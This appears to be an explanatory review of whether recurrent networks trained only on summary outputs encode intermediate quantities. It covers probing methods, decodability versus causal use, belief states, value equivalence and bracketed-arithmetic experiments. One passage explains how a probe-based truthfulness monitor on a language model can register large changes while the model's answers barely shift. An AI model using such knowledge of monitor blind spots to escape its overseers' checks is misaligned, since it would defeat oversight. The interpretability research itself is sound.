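# Do recurrent networks trained only on summary outputs encode intermediate state?

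## Recurrent networks, summary targets and probes

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers often train such a network only on a summary of the sequence, such as the answer to a sum, the reward an agent will go on to collect, or the flow of a river at a gauge. Intermediate quantities, such as a subtotal, the wetness of the soil, or a planned move, are never training targets. To test whether the hidden state encodes them anyway, researchers have mostly fitted a second, much smaller model to the network's activations and checked what it can recover.

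Arithmetic is the clearest case. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks on bracketed expressions such as ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ). For this expression, the network takes in thirteen symbols, including brackets, and outputs one number. Training adjusts the weights by comparing that number with the correct answer, −1, and doesn't specify what the network should hold at any earlier point.

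The 3 is the eighth symbol the network reads. At that point, a person working bracket by bracket would have −1, the value of (2 − 3), and would have set aside the 5 and its minus sign for later. A person keeping a running total would have 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the minus after the 5 reverses every sign in the bracket that follows. Hupkes and colleagues call these the recursive and cumulative strategies. Both give −1 for the full expression, so the final answer doesn't show which one the network used. The network could also have computed neither number and simply stored the symbols until the end.

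### The update and the training signal

A single equation describes the step from one hidden state to the next. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write it as

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that input, and f is the same function at every step. A second function turns the state into an output, y = g(h_t), either once at the end or at every step. In the simplest design f is h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b): two weight matrices, W and U, mix the new input with the old state, b is a constant offset, and tanh squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The function g is often just a weighted sum of the entries of h_t. The arithmetic networks had fifteen such entries. Since h_8 is all that passes from the eighth step to the ninth,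 anything about the first eight symbols that can still affect the answer has to be in it in some form.

Training sends the error the other way. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains the procedure by unfolding the network in time, which turns it into a deep network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. The chain rule of calculus then carries the error E from the output back through the layers:

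∂E/∂h_8 = ∂E/∂h_13 · ∂h_13/∂h_12 · … · ∂h_9/∂h_8

This product, called backpropagation through time, gives the direction in which a small change to h_8 would have reduced the error in the final answer. It does not give a correct value for h_8. Training affects the eighth step only through that step's effect on the final answer, so any content that helps the final answer will serve equally well.

The product also tends to become very small or very large. Suppose the hidden state has one entry, the recurrent weight is 0.5, and we ignore the squashing function. The correction then halves with each step back, so about one two-thousandth of it is left at the 5, eleven steps before the end. With a weight above one, the correction grows instead. In both cases, the network has trouble learning that an early symbol matters to a late answer.

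The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a design from 1997 that deals with the shrinking. It adds a second vector, the cell state, which the network changes by addition rather than by rewriting it from scratch:

c_t = F_t · c_{t-1} + I_t · u_t, and h_t = O_t · tanh(c_t)

Here u_t is the proposed new content, and the dots denote entry-by-entry multiplication. F_t, I_t and O_t are "gates", vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate F_t sets how much old content stays, the input gate I_t sets how much new content enters, and the output gate O_t sets how much of the cell shows in h_t. When the forget gate is at one and the input gate is at zero, the cell keeps its content unchanged and the error passes back through it without shrinking. The output gate can be at zero at the same time, which keeps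 that content out of h_t, so a researcher who examines only h_t may miss content the cell still holds.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, gets a similar effect with one state vector and two gates. Its update gate z_t mixes the old state h_{t-1} with a candidate state h̃_t to give the new state, h_t = z_t · h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t. Its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. In preliminary experiments, Cho and colleagues could not get meaningful results from a plain tanh unit without gates.

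### Three kinds of summary target

The arithmetic network produces one output, after the last symbol. Other summary targets differ in how often they provide an error signal and in what researchers can know about the intermediate quantities.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the usual summary is the value, which is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, V_t = E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …]. The discount factor γ is below one, so later rewards count for less. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs with fifty hidden units to predict the value at every step of a simulated experiment in which an odour announces a probable reward. The network never receives the true value. Its error at each step is δ_t = r_t + γ V̂_{t+1} − V̂_t, which is the reward that arrived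 plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction. The network is therefore corrected at every step, but only on one number, whereas fully describing what an observer could infer about the experiment's state takes twenty-five.

A third kind of target is a measured physical total. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one LSTM to predict river discharge in 669 catchments in Great Britain. For each prediction, the network takes a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation, plus fixed facts about the catchment's terrain, climate, soil and land cover, and outputs the discharge on the last day. Discharge summarizes much of the earlier weather, since precipitation may reach the river at once, soak into the ground or lie for weeks as snow. Soil moisture and snow depth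 were neither inputs nor outputs.

The choice of target affects how reliably researchers can check the intermediate state. They can calculate subtotals from the expression once they have chosen a strategy. In the odour experiment, the researchers wrote the rules that generate the data, so they can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe at each moment. The river study has no such exact reference. Lees and colleagues compared the network mainly with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, which is itself the output of a land-surface model, so a mismatch could come from an error in either the network or the land-surface model.

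### Probes, heads and scores

A probe is a separate model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To fit one, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many sequences, and records the hidden state h_t at each step along with the value z_t that the quantity should have there. A linear probe predicts ẑ_t = A h_t + a, and fitting it means choosing the weights A and offset a that minimize the squared error. If the quantity is a category, the same linear scores feed a classifier. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. Hupkes and colleagues, who call their probes "diagnostic classifiers", fitted one set to the bracket-by-bracket values and another to the running total, and the probes for the running total were much more accurate.

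Most researchers read from all the units together rather than from single units, since nothing forces a network to keep one quantity in one unit. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents software that supports both approaches. The user writes a function that gives the expected value at every step, for instance 1 on each character of the database keyword SELECT and 0 elsewhere. The software then correlates those values with single units or fits a linear classifier to a whole group.

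A probe must be scored on held-out sequences, which were not used to fit it, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its examples. Accuracy is the share of cases the probe gets right. For continuous quantities, the usual score is R², which is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average, and it can be negative on held-out data.

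Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, their probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never", and for many squares the correct label is "never". If that were the correct label for 90 percent of squares, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90 percent accurate but useless. The F1 score addresses this by combining precision P, the share of the probe's predictions of a label that are correct, with recall R, the share of that label's true cases that the probe identifies, as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight. The probe that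 always predicts "never" has an F1 score of about 0.95 for "never" and zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

An auxiliary head can have the same form as a probe, even a single linear layer, but it is an extra output trained alongside the network's main one. Unless engineers block it, the head's error flows back into the network and changes the weights that produce the hidden state. Alain and Bengio describe an example in Inception v3, an image classifier with an auxiliary branch whose error helps to train the rest. If a river model had such a head for soil moisture, soil moisture would be a training target, and finding it in the hidden state would be little evidence of what training on discharge alone produces. A stop-gradient lets the head learn without passing its error back, so the head differs from a probe only in being trained at the same time as the network.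 "Decoder" can refer to any model, probe or head, that reads a quantity out of activations.

### Decodable, computed, used

Suppose a linear probe recovers the running total, 6, from h_8, and does as well on thousands of new expressions. The running total is then decodable from the hidden state, but this doesn't show that the network computes the running total or uses it to reach its answer.

A linear probe can recover a value that the network itself never computed. Suppose a hidden state stored the signed numbers +5, −2 and +3 in three separate entries. A linear probe with a weight of one on each entry would return 6, but the addition would have taken place in the probe. Finding information in a hidden state is therefore weak evidence of computation, since processing can't add information about the input that the input did not already have. Alain and Bengio make this point about ResNet-50,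 a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The raw pixels contain all the information the network receives about a photograph, yet a linear probe on them was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error fell to 31 percent at the last block measured, because the layers had put the information into a form that a linear model can read.

Even that form can arise without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut a linear probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. A probe score therefore needs a baseline from the same probe fitted to the same network before training. The margin over that baseline is more informative than the score itself about whether the network computes something.

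If the network uses the running total, then changing it inside h_8 from 6 to 8 should raise the final answer by 2. Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, because a probe score cannot show whether the network uses the total. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to the method itself, because the researcher fits the probe after the network has finished training and without using the network's original task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled synthetic tests in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy although the task did not need it.

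Philosophers and neuroscientists make distinctions similar to the one here between decodable and used information. Harding's criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that activations carry information about a property and, separately, that the system use that information for its task. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort notions of representation across several fields into information, usable information and information in actual use, and treat linear decodability as a common sign of usable information. Whether the network or the decoder did the computing is a separate question, which matters more for recurrent networks because the intermediate values are themselves the results of calculation.

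A probe can find information that a network doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches containing objects, yet altering those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but altering them could change the answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder mismatch. A linear map recovered the relation between a concept and its parent category in all four language models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found often had only a weak effect on the model's output. None of these networks is recurrent, but the reasoning behind the test doesn't depend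 on the architecture.

These distinctions matter in practice when the hidden quantity is an aim or a plan. A system that learns only from outcomes has no plan in its training data to inspect, so any planning it does has to be read from its activations. Bush and colleagues therefore studied the Sokoban agent in stages. They probed for future moves, tracked how the decoded plan formed and changed, and then altered the plan to test whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

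Relying on a probe alone can make a monitor misleading. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many small features. Removing sixteen features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's sensitivity to them flipped the model's true-or-false answers on 13 percent of statements. Removing sixteen that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6 percent, though it moved the probe's reading nearly five times as far. This is one model on one task, and the probe's direction as a whole does influence the answers. But a monitor built on such a probe could register a large change in "truthfulness" while the model's answers barely changed. The counting networks suggest the opposite failure can also occur, where a linear probe barely registers the information that drives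 the output.

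## What a summary target requires the hidden state to keep

The hidden state must carry whatever can still affect the answer, and the network can drop the rest. If the network always answers correctly, the task alone determines what the hidden state must contain, so a researcher can work this out before recording any activations.

### Which pasts a network can merge

Suppose two different sequences, u and v, leave a network in the same hidden state. The network applies the same update at every step, so if both sequences continue with the same inputs w, the hidden states stay identical and so do the outputs. If the correct answers for uw and vw differ, the network gets at least one of them wrong. A perfect network can therefore give two sequences the same hidden state only if they have the same correct output after every possible continuation, including no further input.

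The idea comes from the theory of formal languages, where a language is a set of strings and the output is yes or no, depending on whether a string belongs to the set. *State Space Realization Theorems For Data Mining* (2009) defines strings u and v as equivalent when, for every string w, either both uw and vw belong to the language or neither does. This sorts all strings into classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise a language exactly when the number of classes is finite. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that the smallest such machine is unique and has one state for each class. One state per class is enough because equivalent strings remain equivalent after one more symbol, so the machine can update the class without knowing which string led to it. The same reasoning works for numerical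 summaries if equivalent strings must give the same number after every continuation, although there may then be infinitely many classes.

After three coin tosses there are eight possible pasts. A network that must report the total number of heads has to separate them into four classes: TTT; HTT, THT and TTH; HHT, HTH and THH; and HHH. If it only has to report whether the total is odd or even, two classes of four pasts each are enough. Neither network needs the order of the tosses. After n tosses there are 2^n possible pasts, but the total requires only n + 1 classes and odd or even still requires only two.

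| What the network must report | What it must keep | Classes after 3 tosses | Classes after 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full sequence | Every toss in order | 8 | 1,048,576 |
| Total number of heads | The count so far | 4 | 21 |
| Whether two heads ever came in a row | Whether a pair has occurred and, if not, whether the last toss was heads | 3 | 3 |
| Whether the total is odd or even | Odd or even so far | 2 | 2 |

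The task of spotting two heads in a row is adapted from *Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019), whose first example is a three-state machine that checks for two b's in a row. In this task, two pasts with the same current answer cannot always be merged. The correct answer is "no" after both HTH and HTT, but one more head changes it to "yes" only after HTH.

The argument also applies to the bracketed sums of Hupkes and colleagues. After reading `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3`, a perfect network must have kept the running total, 6, and whether each open bracket reverses the signs inside it. It does not need the individual numbers 5, 2 and 3. The beginning `( 6 - ( ( 3 - 3` has the same running total and the same brackets, so any continuation gives the same answer for both. The cumulative strategy stores the same information for both beginnings. The recursive strategy stores 5 and −1 for the first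 and 6 and 0 for the second, so it stores more than the task requires, though a network that used this strategy would be just as accurate.

### What the argument leaves open

A network that makes no errors must distinguish certain input histories in its hidden state, but it can compute the answer at any point. To count heads, it could store the three tosses and let the output layer add them. If the output layer is a weighted sum, this wouldn't work for telling whether the number of heads is odd or even, because no weighted sum of three stored tosses gives the right answer in all eight cases. The network would have to do some of the work in its updates, although it could still do that work in the last one. Storing every toss also becomes harder as sequences get longer.

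Networks can also keep more than the minimum, and training may affect how much more. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) trained networks with 100 hidden units on seven simple languages over the letters a and b, giving them the correct verdict after every letter. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on longer, unseen strings within a few passes through the training data. They then built a machine with one state for each prefix of the strings in a sample, and merged two states whenever the network gave both the same verdict and their hidden vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Training beyond perfect accuracy compressed the network's internal state space and made the machine easier to extract. So when the networks first reached perfect accuracy, they still held distinctions that the languages did not require.

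The argument also doesn't determine how the hidden state encodes the information. A network that counts heads might store the count in a single entry as 0, 1, 2 or 3. The count determines whether the total is odd or even, but a linear probe on that entry can't separate 0 and 2 from 1 and 3 because the even and odd values alternate. Hidden states are also vectors of real numbers, so two pasts rarely produce exactly the same one. A network could distinguish two pasts by a difference too small for a probe to detect from a limited sample, provided that later updates amplify it.

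An accurate network may lack a distinction between two pasts that a perfect network would need, because some errors add very little to the loss. Suppose two pasts are equally common and their correct outputs differ by d. A network that merges them does best by predicting the midpoint, which gives a squared error of d²/4. This is 0.25 if d is 1, but only 0.0001 if d is 0.02. If the continuation that reveals the difference follows in only one case out of a thousand, the average error is a thousand times smaller still. Training therefore creates strong pressure to separate two pasts only when the difference between their correct outputs is large and comes up often.

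### Beliefs as a summary of the past

Reward prediction adds uncertainty. The agent usually sees only part of the world, so the correct output is an expectation rather than a definite answer. Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *General Value Function Networks*, call a state s_t sufficient for a target y if, for every i ≥ 0,

p(y_{t+i} | s_t) = p(y_{t+i} | s_t, history up to t)

A state s_t is sufficient if, once we know it, the full history doesn't improve the prediction of the target now or at any later step. Schlegel and colleagues give the example of an agent in a large empty room whose sensors reach only a few metres. In the middle of the room, the agent can't tell from its current readings where the walls are, but it can keep track of its distance from a wall if it remembers touching one. They point out that a sufficient state doesn't have to match the true state of the world,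 and probably won't consist of quantities such as metres and angles. Many different hidden states may predict the target about equally well.

One sufficient state is known in advance: the belief, which gives the probability b(s) of each possible state s of the world. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write out how an ideal observer updates it after taking action a and receiving a new observation o′. With a finite number of states, the rule is

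b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerator over all s′, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a pond may or may not hold fish. Each minute, fish already there stay with probability 0.9, and fish arrive in an empty pond with probability 0.1. A ripple appears with probability 0.8 in a minute with fish and 0.2 in a minute without. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 that there are fish and then sees a ripple raises that belief to 0.8. Because fish may leave or arrive before the next minute, the belief for that minute is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If no ripple then appears, the belief drops to (0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26), or about 0.42.

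Now suppose that every minute with fish earns one point, that the observer sees ripples but not points, and that the discount factor is 0.5. The value is 11/6 if fish are certainly present and 1/6 if they are certainly absent. For a belief b in between, it is the weighted average

V = b × 11/6 + (1 − b) × 1/6 = (1 + 10b)/6

so a belief of 0.8 has a value of 1.5. The ripples that led to the belief make no further difference. When an agent chooses its own actions, value is generally no longer a simple weighted average, but it still depends on the history only through the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues write this as Q(history, a) = Q(b, a), where Q is the highest expected discounted reward after action a. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) likewise obtains the value of a history by first mapping the history to its belief.

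The belief update has the same form as a recurrent network's update, since each computes a new state from the old one and the latest input. Lambrechts and colleagues took this parallel as a reason to look for beliefs in trained networks. The parallel shows that tracking the belief would work, but it doesn't show that a network has to do so.

### How one number can require many

In the pond example, we can solve the formula for the belief, which gives b = (6V − 1)/10. A network that predicts value perfectly must therefore encode the belief, and a probe that finds the belief has found little more than the output. With three or more states, many beliefs can have the same value, so the output no longer determines the belief.

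A network that predicts value at every step may still have to distinguish between such beliefs. Suppose at most one point will arrive, the network's input shows when it does, and the discount factor is again 0.5. In one case the point is certain to arrive at the next step, which gives a value of 0.5. In the other it arrives now with probability one half and otherwise never, which also gives 0.5. If nothing arrives now, the correct prediction at the next step is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a hidden state that held only the number 0.5 could not produce both predictions.

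The same reasoning can recover a whole belief. Let b₀ be the probability that the point arrives now, V_t the correct value now, and V_{t+1} the correct value at the next step if nothing arrives. Then

V_t = b₀ + (1 − b₀) γ V_{t+1}, so b₀ = (V_t − γ V_{t+1}) / (1 − γ V_{t+1})

Two successive values therefore give the probability of an arrival now. The next pair gives the probability of an arrival one step later if nothing has arrived before then, and so on. If the point is certain to arrive and has five possible delays, the belief has four free numbers, and the values along this one continuation determine all of them. A perfect network that might face any such belief has to keep all four, even though each output is a single number.

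A network can merge two beliefs if they lead to the same value predictions after every sequence of future actions and observations that could follow both. If the pond also had a boat whose colour changed from day to day without affecting the fish or the points, a network could merge beliefs that differed only about the colour. Lambrechts and colleagues found that, during training, hidden states lost information about variables irrelevant to the agent's best actions.

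A network can also need to store fewer numbers than a belief has entries. If pasts differ only in the time since the last event, the possible beliefs lie along a single curve, and one number is enough to locate a belief on it. This probably helps explain why a network with only two hidden units can predict value in the odour experiment of Hennig and colleagues, where the full belief has twenty-five entries.

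### Wrong about the world and exact about value

Some agents learn a model of the world, meaning a prediction of the next state and reward for each state and action, and use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how accurate such a model has to be. Their answer uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

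T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state C with equal probability, but a model predicts that it always leads to B. If the value function v is 0 at A, 5 at B and 10 at C, the expected value of the next state is 5 under both the true dynamics and the model, so the model gets the value exactly right despite predicting the wrong state. It gets the expectation wrong for a second function that is 0 at A and B and 4 at C, since the true expectation is 2 and the model's is 0.

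Each additional policy or function can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues show that when the rewards are known, the set of equivalent models has at most S(SA − mk) dimensions, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. With ten states and two actions, a model of the transitions has 180 free numbers. Two policies and five functions reduce this to at most 100, and two policies and ten functions reduce it to zero, leaving only the true model. In experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better behaviour than models trained to predict state transitions, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a game-playing system, as an application of value equivalence.

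Testing a model against all possible functions requires more than reward prediction does, because most functions are not the value of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore required only that a model give each policy its correct value. Many models usually meet this condition, even when it covers every policy. For example, if a state has two parts, x and y, and value depends only on x, a model can give y any dynamics. Planning perfectly with any model that meets the condition for every policy still produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

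*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam, 2022) presents an algorithm for agents that lack the capacity for an exactly equivalent model. The algorithm looks for a simpler model with a bounded loss of performance. An earlier approach, value-aware model learning, penalises a model only for errors that change the expected value of the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this approach with models trained to reconstruct images, which also learn visual details that have nothing to do with reward.

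Given these results, a probe for the colour of the boat could fail on a network that predicts value perfectly. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that the same probe cannot evaluate both a state built for forecasting observations and one built for making decisions. The theory of value equivalence describes models of transitions between states that the agent can already identify, whereas a recurrent network has to construct its state from observations, so the theory does not directly establish what such a network stores. Grimm and colleagues (2020) left open whether value equivalence also determines which state representations will work.

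### When a competent agent must contain a world model

Attempts to prove that good performance requires a model of the world go back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their theorem established less than that. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues explain that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Its notion of a model is also weak, since a policy that takes the same action in every state can qualify. Virgo and colleagues proved a broader result, that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem doesn't imply that a probe would find anything informative.

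Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reached a stronger conclusion in *General agents contain world models* by assuming much more. Their agent fully observes an environment that has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. It takes goals as inputs, including ones with up to n steps in sequence, and achieves each with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

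The proof recovers the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action in state s leads to s′ with an unknown probability of 0.35. We offer the agent a choice between two goals: in twenty attempts, reach s′ at most k times, or reach it more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, because that is where the second outcome becomes the likelier one. The switch between 6 and 7 gives an estimate of about 6.5/20, or 0.33. For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate is at most

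√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit is about 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, and it shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only pursues outcomes of its next action, even perfect choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem concerns what an outsider can work out from the agent's choices across many goals. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. It also doesn't cover partly hidden environments, where recurrent networks are most useful.

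*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to hidden states and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The agent in the proof can act at random after its first choice, and it needs to know the transition probability only to judge which goal is more likely. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, as in the extreme case where every state looks the same.

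Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to the merging argument. Nayebi's agents bet on whether a specified sequence of actions will produce a specified observation, and the theorem gives the minimum cost of confusing two histories that call for opposite bets. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after the other. An agent with the same memory for both has to bet in the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average. An agent that told them apart would win 75 percent of the time. The relative loss, or regret, is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third. In general, if every such probability is at least g away from one half, and a share q of the tests involves merged histories of this kind, then

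average regret ≥ q × 2g/(1 + 2g)

With g = 0.25 and q = 0.3, average regret is at least 0.1, so an agent with lower average regret must merge fewer of these histories. The result applies to average performance and to agents that choose at random, and it doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

The theorem covers only distinctions that the bets test. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same bet, and Nayebi proved that an agent's bets can be perfect and still fail to determine the underlying probabilities. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with different chances of winning solves this, because the point at which it switches reveals its estimate. If two agents face the same bets, approach zero regret and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must group the tested histories in the same way, though they may encode the groups differently.

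A network trained to predict value outputs a number rather than a bet, so its target distinguishes a 0.6 chance of reward from a 0.9 chance. But it usually predicts one kind of reward under one policy, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues requires competence at a whole family of goals. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such a network contains a general model of its environment. What the network must contain depends on which differences between histories change its future value predictions, and on how much error remains after training.

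## Tests on arithmetic and formal languages, where the intermediate values are known

Hupkes and colleagues trained twenty GRUs and twenty plain tanh networks, all with fifteen hidden units, to find out which strategy networks use on bracketed sums. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers from −10 to 10, with 3,000 expressions of each length. The only training signal was the squared error of the final answer, which the output layer computed as a weighted sum of the last hidden state. The test expressions had up to nine numbers and included lengths absent from training.

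Most of the GRUs generalised, and their error rose slowly as expressions got longer. Three of the plain networks failed even on unseen expressions with three numbers. Hupkes (2020) added twenty LSTMs in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, and these also generalised. The best plain network had a much larger error than the average gated one. The gated networks had evidently learned something general about brackets.

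### Two ways to work out a bracketed sum

A procedure that follows the recursive strategy one symbol at a time needs a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. When a bracket opens, the procedure puts the current value and the pending operator on the stack and starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it removes them from the stack and uses the operator to combine the saved value with the bracket's value.

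The cumulative strategy stores no sub-results, but it has to keep track of the running total and the sign that applies to the next number. A minus reverses the sign, an opening bracket puts the current sign on a stack, and a closing bracket restores it. The steps below show both procedures for the expression ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), without the zeros that the recursive one also stores.

| Symbol | Recursive: current value | Recursive: set aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: sign |
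|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | | 5 | + |
| - | 5 | | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5, minus | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5, minus | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 5, minus | 3 | − |
| - | 2 | 5, minus | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 5, minus | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 5, minus | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 5, minus | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | 5, minus | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | | −1 | + |

The two sets of values have a correlation of −0.08 across all thirteen symbols, so this expression separates the strategies well. In ( ( 9 - 5 ) - 2 ), where every inner bracket comes first, both strategies give the same value after every symbol, so expressions like this one don't separate them at all.

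### What the probes recovered

Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear probes to the best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the decoded running total correlated at 0.95 with the correct one, compared with 0.52 for the recursive values. A probe for the sign was right 98 to 100 percent of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93 percent on those with nine. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy and probably doesn't keep a stack of sub-results.

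Two of the fifteen units changed sharply whenever the sign changed, but the output layer gave one of them almost no weight. If that unit affects the answer, it must do so through later hidden states.

The cumulative strategy fits poorly on right-branching expressions such as ( 9 - ( 5 - ( 2 - 3 ) ) ), where every inner bracket comes last. The probes did badly on these expressions but very well on left-branching ones. *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016), an earlier version of the study, attributed this to the difficulty of using a large stack. The later paper argues instead that right-branching expressions should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because all their brackets close after the last number and the strategy never needs the signs it has stored.

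Another possible explanation is that the network had lost the correct total, so the probe could not find it. In a left-branching expression, the sign of each number is the operator in front of it. In a right-branching one, each minus reverses the sign of every number after it, so a number's sign depends on whether the count of minuses before it is odd or even. The example above works out as 9 − 5 + 2 − 3. A network that relied mostly on the nearest operator would do well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones, and the GRUs did make much larger errors on the right-branching ones.

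The probe did best on left-branching expressions, but those results don't distinguish between the two strategies, so the evidence for the cumulative strategy comes from expressions with mixed branching.

The timing also doesn't match. The running total changes only when a number arrives, and in the table it stays at 5 for four symbols in a row, but the decoded total changed at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that the network integrates information more gradually than the strategy does. Some of the drift could also come from the probe, since each new symbol alters the hidden state and an imperfect linear fit will pick up part of that change. Altering the decoded total and checking the effect on the final answer could have helped decide between these explanations, but the study only used decoding.

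Neither version of the study reported a probe of an untrained GRU, so it's unclear how much of the 0.95 came from training. In some networks, random recurrent weights can track parity without training. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, considered a network that multiplies each hidden unit by one random number when it reads a 0 and by another when it reads a 1. If the number for 0 is positive and the number for 1 is negative, the unit changes sign with every 1, so its sign shows whether the count of 1s is odd or even. With enough units, a random network almost certainly contains a suitable one, and training only the output layer on two examples then solves the task.

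That is the same odd-or-even information that determines the sign in a right-branching sum. A GRU works differently, so the proof doesn't predict what an untrained GRU would score. Comparing two strategies on the same hidden states is a partial safeguard, but the running total could be easier to decode than the recursive values even before training.

### Networks that accept or reject strings

A yes-or-no label for a whole string carries even less information than a sum. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained about 500 recurrent networks, each on a different randomly generated language. They knew each language's minimal automaton, the smallest machine that labels every string correctly, which had up to fourteen states. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They made the other half by swapping or shuffling the characters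 of valid strings until the strings were no longer valid, so a network couldn't succeed just by spotting unfamiliar characters.

They then ran each network and its automaton on the same strings and trained decoders to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state. Decoding accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the number of automaton states grew. Non-linear decoders did no better than linear ones, which suggests that using linear decoders wasn't what limited accuracy.

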